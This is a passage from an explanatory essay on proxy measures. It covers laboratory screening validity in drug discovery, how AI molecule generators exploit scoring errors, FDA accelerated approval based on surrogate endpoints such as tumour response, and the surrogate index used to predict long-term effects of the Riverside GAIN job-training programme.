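The formula assumes that scores are as informative at the very top, where companies choose compounds, as they are in the middle. Suppose that one compound in 10,000 gets a falsely high score, for example by glowing in a test that measures light. These compounds score six standard deviations above the mean and, on average, do nothing for patients. Across the whole library, they reduce a correlation of 0.5 only to 0.499, a change too small for anyone to notice.

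Compounds that score well in the laboratory without helping patients still ruin a large search. Testing more compounds makes the choice worse, because one of these is more likely to rank first. In a library of 1,000 compounds, the chance of this is 10%, and the expected benefit of the top-ranked compound is 1.47, compared with 1.62 if there were no such compounds. With 10,000 compounds, the chance is 63% and the expected benefit is 0.71. With 100,000, it happens almost every time, and the expected benefit is close to zero.

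Usefulness in people may not follow a normal distribution either. If most compounds do nothing and a handful cure, the average benefit of the selected compound is a poor guide to the chance of a cure. Scannell and Bosley reran their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. They also limit their conclusions to early research, where good candidates are rare; by phase III, most of the obvious failures have been dropped.

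### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and stroke

Scannell and colleagues give the search for antibiotics as a historical example. Around 1930, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on bacteria in culture and on infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in culture, because the body has to convert it into its active form. He would have rejected it if he had tested only on bacteria in culture. Further work on the dye led to Prontosil, the first useful drug of its kind.

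By the mid-1990s, companies were screening large libraries of compounds against single proteins that bacteria need to survive. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found five promising leads but no broad-spectrum antibiotic worth taking into trials. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens without finding a credible drug. A compound that binds to an isolated protein may never get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium may pump it out again, whereas earlier tests in infected mice had checked for all of these problems at once.

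In the simple model, the best of 200 candidates has an expected benefit of 2.20 if the test's validity is 0.8, while the best of ten million has 1.06 if the validity is 0.2. These correlations are illustrative, because nobody measured the real ones. The comparison is also weak because the later searches were for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and their libraries contained too many unsuitable compounds. Scannell and colleagues reply that the industry found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with methods Domagk would have recognised. But Domagk's screen is famous because it worked, so a fair comparison would include the small screens of his time that found nothing.

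Hepatitis C is a stronger case because a new test arrived while the disease stayed the same. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. A decade later, a team reported the first replicons, which are shortened viral genomes that lack the genes for the virus's outer structure but can still copy themselves inside cultured cells. Researchers could add a gene that makes the cells glow and use the brightness to measure how fast the replicons copied themselves. Companies used replicons to discover most of the first classes of drugs that attack the virus directly, and to refine all of them. These drugs replaced a harsh and often ineffective treatment with a quick cure.

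The replicon was less lifelike than the whole virus, but it reproduced the part that the drugs had to stop and gave consistent readings. In stroke research, live animals looked far more realistic but were a much worse guide to which drugs would work in patients. A 2007 review that Scannell and colleagues quote counted at least 883 drugs with some evidence of success in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and only two clearly worked. For one drug, tirilazad, the typical delay before treatment was 10 minutes in the animal studies and five hours in the failed human trials.

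Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use because they lead to good drugs. Those drugs become cheap once their patents expire, which leaves companies little reason to keep working on the disease. Bad tests stay in use because the problem remains unsolved. This could help explain why the cost of each new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, while DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. This is a hypothesis, and Scannell also lists other causes, including stricter regulators and competition from older drugs.

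### Why validity is so hard to measure

To measure a test's validity directly, researchers would need patient results for a representative sample of all the drug candidates tested, including those with poor scores. The rejected candidates never reach patients, so nobody learns which would have worked.

Trial results understate how well a laboratory test predicts patient benefit, because only candidates that scored well reach patients. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with benefit across all candidates, the correlation is only about 0.23 among the top 1%. For a test with a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 0.18. Telling the two tests apart would take about 760 candidates per test if companies ran trials on good and bad scorers alike, but between 5,000 and 6,000 per test if they try only the top 1%. By comparison, In Vivo counted 10,954 programmes in the entire industry.

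Even these numbers depend on every programme producing a usable result. Companies drop many drugs for reasons unrelated to the test, and the rest take years or decades to succeed or fail. Few people have a strong reason to investigate afterwards. In the interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (Lubroth), Scannell says that researchers rarely admit their disease models are bad because they fear that managers will cut their programmes. He and his colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers that companies prepared for doctors running phase I trials. Fewer than a third included any attempt to justify the choice of animal model.

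One partial remedy is to run drugs with known effects in people through a laboratory test and see whether it ranks them correctly. This is practical where many drugs have already been in human trials, so it helps least with diseases that have no good treatment. Researchers can also look for early signs of success in the records of past programmes. Programmes aimed at a target with support from human genetics have been about twice as likely to succeed as others, and this support is one of the few early signs with a measured link to success in patients.

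### What AI models for drug design optimise

Many drug-design systems work like reinforcement learning, with a generator that proposes molecules and a scoring function that supplies the reward. The score may come from a model trained on laboratory measurements to predict how strongly a molecule will bind to the target protein, or it may be a docking score, which estimates how well the molecule fits into a pocket in the protein's surface. Designers usually add scores for properties such as solubility. A computer can calculate all of these scores in seconds or minutes, but none of them measures benefit to a patient.

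A generator can exploit the errors in such a score. Many docking programs add up the estimated contributions of contacts between molecule and protein, so extra atoms tend to raise the score even when they make the molecule too large or greasy to be a useful drug. A learned predictor is most reliable for molecules like those in its training data. For other molecules, some of its errors are large and favourable, and a search for high scores finds them. In the earlier example, a screen found compounds with falsely high scores by chance, at a rate of one in 10,000. A generator searches for them systematically, so the correlation measured on an ordinary library no longer applies.

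Human chemists had a version of this problem before generators existed. Scannell told Lubroth that the first companies to search by target made compounds bind as strongly as possible before looking at anything else, and that the resulting compounds had too many other faults for later work to fix. By contrast, he recalled, chemists developing drugs against stomach acid in the early 1970s did some of their work in live animals, measuring the drug's effect, its passage through the body and its side effects together. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but it was harder to improve one measure at the expense of the rest.

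Designers can penalise large molecules, keep the generator close to known chemistry, and make the most promising compounds to test whether they bind. Feeding those results back into the model corrects its errors about binding but not a mistaken choice of target, because laboratory binding tests don't show whether blocking a protein will help patients.

### The trial record

In *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up*, an opinion column in MedCity News, the biotech founder Andrew Ryscavage counts about 175 AI-originated programmes that have entered human trials. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved none of them. It is too early to conclude much from this, because a drug that entered phase I in 2020 would win approval around 2030 at the average pace. At the industry's usual success rate, about 12 of the 175 would eventually be approved.

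DSP-1181 was an early showpiece for faster drug design. The British company Exscientia designed it for the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo in about 12 months, compared with the usual time of roughly five years. It reached phase I trials, but its developers dropped it in 2021 because it did not meet their criteria.

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease that causes progressive scarring. In a phase IIa trial, the drug had a strong safety record and showed an encouraging sign of benefit. The trial was small and its design could not prove that the drug works, so the choice of target remains unproven.

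Other programmes have failed to show a benefit in patients. BenevolentAI's system searched the scientific literature for links between diseases and targets, and its lead drug was a cream for eczema. The drug failed a mid-stage trial even though the molecule seemed to do what its designers intended, which suggests that the target was wrong. Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and chose REC-994, an existing compound, for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. The drug met its safety goal in phase II, but Recursion abandoned it in May 2025 when longer follow-up showed no lasting improvement. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines, is the furthest advanced of the drugs in the column and is entering phase III.

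Success rates for whole groups of drugs are more informative than individual stories. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I, a substantially higher rate than the others. In phase II the two groups did about equally well. Too few of the AI-enabled drugs had been through phase III for a useful comparison, and the whole AI-enabled group is small.

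### Better tests or just more of them

Roland's figures are the best evidence that AI improves validity as well as speed. If AI were only pushing weak drugs through phase I, more of them should fail in phase II, and so far they have not. If the whole industry raised its phase I success rate from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, 10.6% of drugs would reach approval instead of 6.7%. That would be a large gain, but 72% of the drugs that enter phase II would still fail there.

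The pattern fits the most common use of AI in these programmes, which Roland reports is designing a molecule for a target that biologists already know. Better design should make a drug safer and improve how the body absorbs and processes it, which helps in phase I. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and if it does not, a better molecule for that target will not help them either.

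There are reasons to expect more from AI. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, worked because its training data contained the information it needed. Parts of a protein that touch each other tend to change together as the protein evolves, which leaves a pattern in the sequences. Ryscavage argues in MedCity News that antibody design has similarly informative data. In early 2020, BenevolentAI's system also correctly identified baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that first build a realistic test, often with human tissue or data, and then use AI to run it at a larger scale. In the simple model, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 and testing ten times as many candidates increases the expected benefit from 1.62 to 2.31, more than either change alone.

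He worries about companies that choose a biological test because it is easy to automate. Feeding AI with data from poor models, he told Lubroth, "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". Ryscavage points to a study in *Nature Methods* of large AI models trained on cell data. None of them predicted how cells would respond to a change they had not seen better than a simple average of the responses in the training data did. Earlier technologies also made parts of drug research vastly cheaper without making new drugs cheaper.

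AI probably helps chemists make better molecules, but nobody has yet shown that it chooses better targets. More phase II results would show whether it does, but they take years. Isomorphic Labs, the company built on AlphaFold, plans its first human trials for the end of 2026. At the average pace, its first drug would finish phase II in late 2032 and win approval in 2037, if it gets that far.

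## Tumour response and biomarkers in place of survival in drug approval

The drug company waited four years for enough patients to die before it could judge compound A. If compound A is a cancer drug, doctors can see on scans within months whether tumours are shrinking. In the United States, the company may be able to sell the drug on that evidence and find out later whether patients live longer. Unlike the laboratory scores that companies use to choose compounds for human trials, a surrogate endpoint such as tumour shrinkage can be the basis for approving a drug for sale.

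### How accelerated approval works

The FDA has offered accelerated approval since 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, when the usual long trials kept new drugs from dying patients. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a 2026 report by Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, counts 278 such approvals up to 2021. They wrote it for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American body that assesses whether drugs are worth their price.

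Accelerated approval is only for serious conditions with few existing treatments. The company first runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint. In cancer this is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, or progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. The FDA then judges whether the result is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit, meaning an effect on how patients feel, function or survive. This standard is lower than the one for a validated surrogate such as LDL cholesterol. A body of evidence shows that lowering LDL cholesterol with drugs reduces heart disease, so a drug that lowers it can get regular approval straight away.

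Once the FDA approves the drug, the company can sell it while running a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, usually by asking the company to give it up. Each approval covers a particular use, or indication, so a drug can lose one indication and stay on sale for others.

The first trial is often small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that had progressed from accelerated to regular approval. The first trial measured response rate for 86 of them and had no comparison group for 70, and the median number of patients was 143. Tumours rarely shrink on their own, so a response rate is informative even without a comparison group, whereas survival times vary so much between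 patients that they are hard to interpret without one.

### When a surrogate can replace survival

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions under which a trial can use a surrogate in place of the true outcome. Call the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. The treatment must affect both S and T, and S must predict T. The hardest condition to meet is that, given the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the treatment:

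$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Two groups of patients whose tumours responded equally must have the same prospects, even if only one group took the drug. For survival times, Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, write the condition with the hazard λ, which is the death rate at time t among patients who are still alive:

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t))$$

Suppose that S is simply response or no response, and T is survival for two years. The condition then determines how much a drug will help:

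$$\Delta_T = \left[P(T \mid S=1) - P(T \mid S=0)\right] \times \Delta_S$$

Here Δ_S is the drug's effect on the response rate and Δ_T is its effect on two-year survival. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients respond to the existing treatment, and 40 of 100 respond to a new drug. On the existing treatment, 80% of responders and 40% of the other patients survive two years. The formula predicts a gain of 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 more survivors per 100 patients. The table compares this prediction with the results for two drugs that break the condition.

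| Alive after two years | Existing treatment | New drug, condition holds | New drug, toxic | New drug, only shrinks tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | 16 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Other patients | 32 of 80 | 24 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| All patients | 48 | 56 | 46 | 48 |

The toxic drug shrinks tumours as well as the good one does, but its side effects lower everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The last drug shrinks tumours in 20 extra patients without changing when any of them die. In all four columns, responders survive more often than other patients, so patient records would show a strong link between response and survival. Yet compared with the existing treatment, the toxic drug doubles the response rate and leaves fewer patients alive.

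Doctors' reactions to the surrogate can also weaken its link with the treatment's effect on survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes this as arguably the most important reason why a surrogate misleads. If a breast tumour does not disappear under the first treatment, the doctor may prescribe stronger drugs after surgery. More patients on the weaker first treatment then get the stronger drugs, so they may live as long as patients on the better one.

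Prentice's condition is hard to check, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Statisticians now prefer to compare many trials. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on survival in each trial, then use R² to measure how well the first predicts the second. R² is the share of the variation in survival effects that the surrogate effects explain. A correlation between the surrogate and survival across patients cannot replace this measure. R² is the square of a predictive validity in which the candidates are treatments instead of laboratory compounds.

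A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes without reliably predicting a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, in which the surrogate was the complete disappearance of the tumour before surgery. Patients whose tumours disappeared had less than half the rate of relapse, progression or death of other patients. Across trials, however, treatments' effects on the surrogate were only weakly related to their effects on these outcomes (R² = 0.03, a correlation of about 0.17). The FDA still accepts this surrogate for accelerated approval but requires evidence on long-term outcomes for full approval.

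Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate for survival in one type of early breast cancer, with an R² of 0.85 across eight trials with 21,480 patients. It took about six years for 20% of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial. A good surrogate may become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, R² for progression-free survival was 0.98 when patients had few other options after their cancer grew, but 0.46 in a later analysis that included more recent trials. Newer treatments may have weakened the link by changing how long patients lived after their cancer progressed.

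### Heartbeats, HIV and amyloid

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed a sensible way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea with three drugs. By March 1989, doctors had tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients, who had all already succeeded on the surrogate, entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

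According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final totals in NEJM Journal Watch (1991) were 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Most of the extra deaths were from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

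CAST showed that suppressing these beats was a bad surrogate for these two drugs in people with recent heart attacks. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too widely, to other heart conditions without direct evidence of the same harm. Evidence that a surrogate fails in one setting, like evidence that it works, may not apply to other settings.

HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in a millilitre of blood, has been far more reliable. The virus destroys the immune cells whose loss leads to AIDS, so a drug that stops it from multiplying acts on the cause of the illness. In a trial of 1,156 patients reported in 1997, adding the drug indinavir to two older ones lowered viral load and reduced the share of patients who developed AIDS or died, from 11% to 6%. Trials of HIV drugs in patients new to treatment now usually measure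 how many have fewer than 50 copies of the virus per millilitre after 48 weeks, without waiting to count deaths. Kaltenboeck and colleagues include early access to HIV drugs among the main achievements of accelerated approval.

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, clears plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe that these plaques set off the damage to brain cells. The FDA already had trial results on patients' mental decline, and its advisory committee had voted against regular approval, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval based on plaque reduction. Three committee members resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, but Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for the drug only if researchers gathered more evidence. Biogen dropped the drug three years after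 its approval, as Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026) recounts. It ended the confirmatory trial at the same time, so the trial never established whether the drug helped patients.

Other drugs provided better evidence about plaque removal as a surrogate. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count eight plaque-clearing antibodies that have been through phase III trials. The drugs cleared plaque strongly, but only two, lecanemab and donanemab, showed any sign of slowing mental decline. Plaque removal may well help some patients, but it does not reliably predict which drugs will help.

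All three surrogates were biologically plausible, so no one could have identified the good one by plausibility alone. The useful evidence came from randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and what happened to patients.

### How often trials confirm the benefit

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 were off the market, and 7 were still waiting after a median of 6.3 years. In confirmatory trials, 20 of the 46 had improved survival or quality of life and 19 had not, while results for the other 7 were not available. At least 9 of the 29 indications therefore gained regular approval without a demonstrated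 improvement in either.

This was possible because many confirmatory trials also rely on surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that, of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, the FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on response rates. It granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. If a drug gets its first approval for shrinking tumours and its second for delaying their growth, the second trial checks one surrogate against another.

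Some drugs without a confirmed benefit may still help patients, because trials may be too small to detect a real gain in survival. Many trials also allow patients in the comparison group to switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which is kinder to those patients but hides part of the drug's effect. But AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes that a statistically clear improvement may be too small to matter to patients, so the count of 20 could be too generous.

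Tibau and colleagues studied 102 indications that had all won regular approval, so their analysis leaves out the failures. Even so, only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed improved survival, and only 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life showed an improvement there. The results were better on a European scale that combines survival, side effects, quality of life and other measures of benefit, with 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored showing a high benefit.

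Indications with a survival benefit also reached regular approval sooner, after a median of 2.15 years compared with 3.70 years for the others. Early results therefore make accelerated approval look better than it is. Part of the delay is avoidable, since indications whose confirmatory trials had started before accelerated approval took a median of 2.78 years, compared with 5.59 years for those whose trials had not.

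Outside cancer, there is less evidence on how often surrogates lead to real benefits. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reports on an analysis of 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024, including 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases. Nineteen had converted to regular approval, 10 of them based on surrogates, and only 3 of the 50 had left the market. In 7 of the 19, the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the first trial. Such a trial may show that an effect on the surrogate is repeatable or lasting, but it cannot show whether the surrogate predicts anything patients care about.

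The FDA approved voxelotor, a drug for sickle cell disease, in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Later data showed that patients on the drug had more of the painful crises that damage organs and increase the risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

### The value of earlier access

Supporters of accelerated approval accept that some of the drugs will fail, but they argue that people with fatal diseases may die before a long trial ends. Tibau and colleagues put the time gained for important drugs at about three years. Merck credits the pathway with a similar gain for Keytruda, an immune therapy that greatly improved ten-year survival in advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months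 per patient.

About half of the 39 cancer indications with results in Liu and colleagues' analysis had shown a benefit. At those odds, selling drugs early helps patients on average if the effective drugs do more good than the failed ones do harm, assuming similar numbers of people take each kind for similar lengths of time. A failed drug that does nothing would not change this balance much, at least medically, but one as harmful as the drugs in CAST, which caused nearly five extra deaths per hundred patients in ten months, could easily shift it.

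Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose confirmatory trials had missed their original deadlines. About one in six Medicare patients who took a cancer drug with accelerated approval received one that later left the market.

The case for accepting a surrogate is strongest in rare diseases, because there may never be enough patients to measure the true outcome well. Fewer than 150 living Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles. A two-arm trial would need 126 patients, most of the Americans who have the disease, to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. In September 2025 the FDA approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, using the strength of the muscles that straighten the knee as the surrogate.

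### When the surrogate becomes the target

Cancer drug developers have traditionally given patients the highest dose they can tolerate. This made sense for older chemotherapy, in which the effect on the tumour and the harm to the patient both rose with the dose. For many newer drugs, a higher dose adds side effects but little benefit, yet a company that needs a high response rate has little reason to try a lower dose. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that some drugs have delayed tumour growth but shortened lives, most often when the effect on the tumour was small or the treatment was very toxic. The FDA asked Amgen to study a lower dose of its lung cancer drug sotorasib. Patients on the higher dose lived slightly longer but had much worse side effects, and Amgen continued with the higher dose.

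Response rate has also become a more common basis for approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on an analysis of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. Response rate was the main endpoint for 10% of approvals in the first five years and 42.6% in the last five, while overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. The change partly reflects better drugs, since a treatment that shrinks most tumours may not need a large trial to show it works. But the researchers consider response rate a weaker guide to overall survival than progression-free survival is.

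They also found that most recent approvals based on surrogates were regular approvals, which do not require the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires. For these drugs, the FDA has accepted the proxy without arranging any later check on it.

### Acting on the result

A confirmatory trial is a delayed test of both the drug and the surrogate used to approve it. Occasional real experiments play a similar role in AI training, where they correct a predicted reward. But a failed confirmatory trial only has an effect if someone takes the drug off the market or stops trusting the surrogate.

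Companies have often been slow to provide confirmatory results. The FDA approved pralatrexate for a rare lymphoma in 2009, but its confirmatory trial will not finish until 2030. Doctors had begun to use the drug routinely before the company had a trial under way, which made it harder to recruit patients. In late 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require companies to have confirmatory trials under way before approval. The law also introduced progress reports every 180 days and a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Under FDA guidance issued by 2025, a trial counts as under way only if it has begun to enrol patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date.

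Enforcement has also become tougher. The FDA withdrew six cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly with the companies' agreement. When a company contested the withdrawal of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, the process took 30 months. Under the new procedure, withdrawing the blood cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months. Accelerated approval remains in regular use, with 14 new approvals in 2025 by early December, according to FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*.

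Even a clear trial result may not settle whether a drug should be approved. Elevidys is a $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys children's muscles. In its confirmatory trial, children on the drug improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parents and patient groups valued gains on other measures, such as how quickly a child could stand up, and the FDA granted regular approval for children who could still walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that shipments stop, but partly reversed the decision when families protested. People who badly want a treatment may read a disappointing result differently from a statistician, and they have a legitimate say in which outcomes count.

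Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that the FDA has no process for reconsidering a surrogate after a confirmatory trial fails. In their April 2026 ICER report, they propose that the agency systematically assess the evidence for each surrogate and announce in advance how much improvement it expects in patients. If a trial then failed, the FDA would publish an explanation of what went wrong. They also want outside advisers to review every accelerated approval, and insurers to pay prices that reflect the expected benefit and change as evidence comes in. According to Newsmax, the National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include Biogen and Eli Lilly, maintains that the accelerated approval pathway is largely working as intended.

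In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency would review past accelerated approvals and compare the surrogates with clinical outcomes, according to BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh's biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025). He also asked companies to avoid letting patients switch treatments in confirmatory trials. Such a review needs steady leadership, but by mid-2026 the centre's acting director was the sixth person to run it since January 2025, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026).

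Such a review could improve many later decisions, because a finding about one surrogate bears on every future drug that relies on it. But there are few results to learn from, because even a trial with thousands of patients contributes only one or a few comparisons between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. For tumour disappearance in breast cancer, data from 12 trials with nearly 12,000 patients were consistent with an R² anywhere between 0 and 0.25. Buyse and colleagues argue that reliable estimates require patient-level data from all the relevant randomised trials. The FDA receives much of this data from competing companies, but confidentiality rules limit what it can publish. ICER has proposed public accounts of failed trials, which would probably require a change in the law.

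## Early employment in place of nine-year results in job training

The outcome that matters in job training is steady work at better pay, which takes many years to confirm. Official records show within months whether participants have jobs, what they earn and whether they still receive welfare. Economists can therefore combine many surrogates when they evaluate a program, whereas regulators usually judge a cancer drug on one at a time.

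Few randomised trials last long enough to confirm whether early employment predicts long-term results. *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Chen and Ritzwoller, 2022) cites a review of early childhood programmes that found only one randomised evaluation with results on later employment. The trial of California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) programme is an exception. The state set up GAIN in the 1980s to help people on welfare find work, and the research organisation MDRC tested it in six counties. Welfare recipients were randomly assigned to the programme or to a control group without access to its extra services. MDRC's *GAIN* covers 33,000 people who entered between early 1988 and mid-1990, with at least three years of follow-up.

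Riverside's GAIN programme urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties concentrated more on education and training. Riverside was also strict. According to *Riverside GAIN Program*, about a third of its participants faced enforcement for not complying in their first year, and 6% eventually lost some of their benefits. The programme cost about $3,000 per participant in 1994 dollars and saved the government more than that.

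The economists Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman later used unemployment insurance records to follow participants in four of the counties for nine years, or 36 quarters. In Riverside, 4,405 people had entered the programme and 1,040 the control group. Averaged over the nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and earnings by $249 a quarter, in 1999 dollars. Most of the gain came early. The running averages that Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) report in *The Surrogate Index* imply roughly the following gains in each period:

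| Quarters after entry | Gain in employment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 11.7 |
| 7 to 12 | 9.9 |
| 13 to 18 | 6.9 |
| 19 to 24 | 5.5 |
| 25 to 30 | 2.5 |
| 31 to 36 | 1.9 |

An official who assumed that the gain at 18 months would last would have expected nearly twice the actual nine-year average.

### Building a surrogate index

A surrogate index combines several short-term outcomes to predict a long-term one. Athey and colleagues tested whether such an index could have accurately predicted Riverside's long-term results. They treated Riverside's results after the first few quarters as unknown.

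The first step uses people outside the experiment. Athey and colleagues took 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignored who had been in the programme, and fitted a regression to their nine-year records:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_S^{\top} S_i + \beta_X^{\top} X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Y is the share of the 36 quarters in which person i had a job. S contains employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each of the early quarters, so six quarters of data provide 18 short-term measures. X contains characteristics from before the programme, such as ethnicity and past earnings, and ε is the part of Y that the regression doesn't explain. The fitted coefficients β weight each measure by how much it helps to predict long-term employment, so researchers don't have to decide for themselves how much work should count relative to time off welfare.

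Next, the regression supplies a predicted outcome, Ŷ, for every person in the Riverside experiment. The last step compares the average prediction in the two arms:

$$\hat\tau = \text{mean}(\hat Y \mid \text{programme}) - \text{mean}(\hat Y \mid \text{control})$$

Ŷ does the same job as the value function in reinforcement learning.

In an invented example with a single early measure, 60% of the people in old records who had a job early on also had one years later, compared with 30% of the rest. A training programme raises early employment from 40% to 50%. The index predicts later employment of 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42% for the control group and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45% for the trainees. This 3-point gain equals the 10-point early gain multiplied by 0.3, the difference in later employment between people with and without early jobs.

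### Three assumptions and their errors

The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold. The first is that treatment is unconfounded, meaning that nothing affecting the outcomes also influenced who got the training, except factors the analyst has adjusted for. Random assignment ensures this. Without it, caseworkers might send the most employable people to training. If half of the 10-point early gain came from such selection, training would account for only 1.5 of the predicted 3 points.

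Surrogacy requires training to affect later employment only through the early measures. This is Prentice's condition from drug trials, applied to the whole set of measures at once. If training also builds skills that raise later employment by 2 points among all trainees, whether or not they found a job early, the index estimates a gain of 3 points when the true gain is 5.

Comparability requires people with the same early record and background to have the same prospects in the old data as in the experiment. Suppose early jobs have become less secure since the old data were collected, so only 45% of people with an early job now go on to have a later one. Each early job then adds 15 points, instead of 30, to a person's chance of later employment, and the true gain is 1.5 points.

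| | Index predicts | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 3 points | 3 points |
| Half the early gain is selection | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| Training also builds skills | 3 points | 5 points |
| Early jobs are less secure than before | 3 points | 1.5 points |

The early data are identical in all four cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them which one applies. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that an analyst who has only early results from the experiment and old records from elsewhere cannot test the assumptions.

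They also derive formulas for the errors from the second and third assumptions. In a randomised trial with one yes-or-no early measure s, the two errors add up as follows:

$$\tau - \hat\tau = \sum_s \left[m_1(s) - m_0(s)\right] P_1(s) + \sum_s \left[m_0(s) - m_{\text{old}}(s)\right]\left[P_1(s) - P_0(s)\right]$$

Here m is average later employment among people with early result s, and P is the share of people with that result. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark trainees and controls. The first sum is the effect of training that bypasses the early measure, such as the 2 points from skills. The second sum is the error from old records that no longer apply. Each of its terms multiplies two differences, so the error is small if training hardly changes the early measure. The error also disappears if later employment has fallen equally for everyone, because the fall cancels out when the two groups are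 compared.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an educational programme that raises wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills. A mathematics test alone would miss two of these three routes. Even when a programme works through a single skill that nobody can observe directly, a written and an oral exam together usually capture more of that skill than either alone.

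### The test in Riverside

With six quarters of data, the index predicted a nine-year employment gain of 6.1 points. The experiment's own answer was 6.4.

| Quarters of data used | Average gain so far | Nine-year gain predicted by the index | Standard error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
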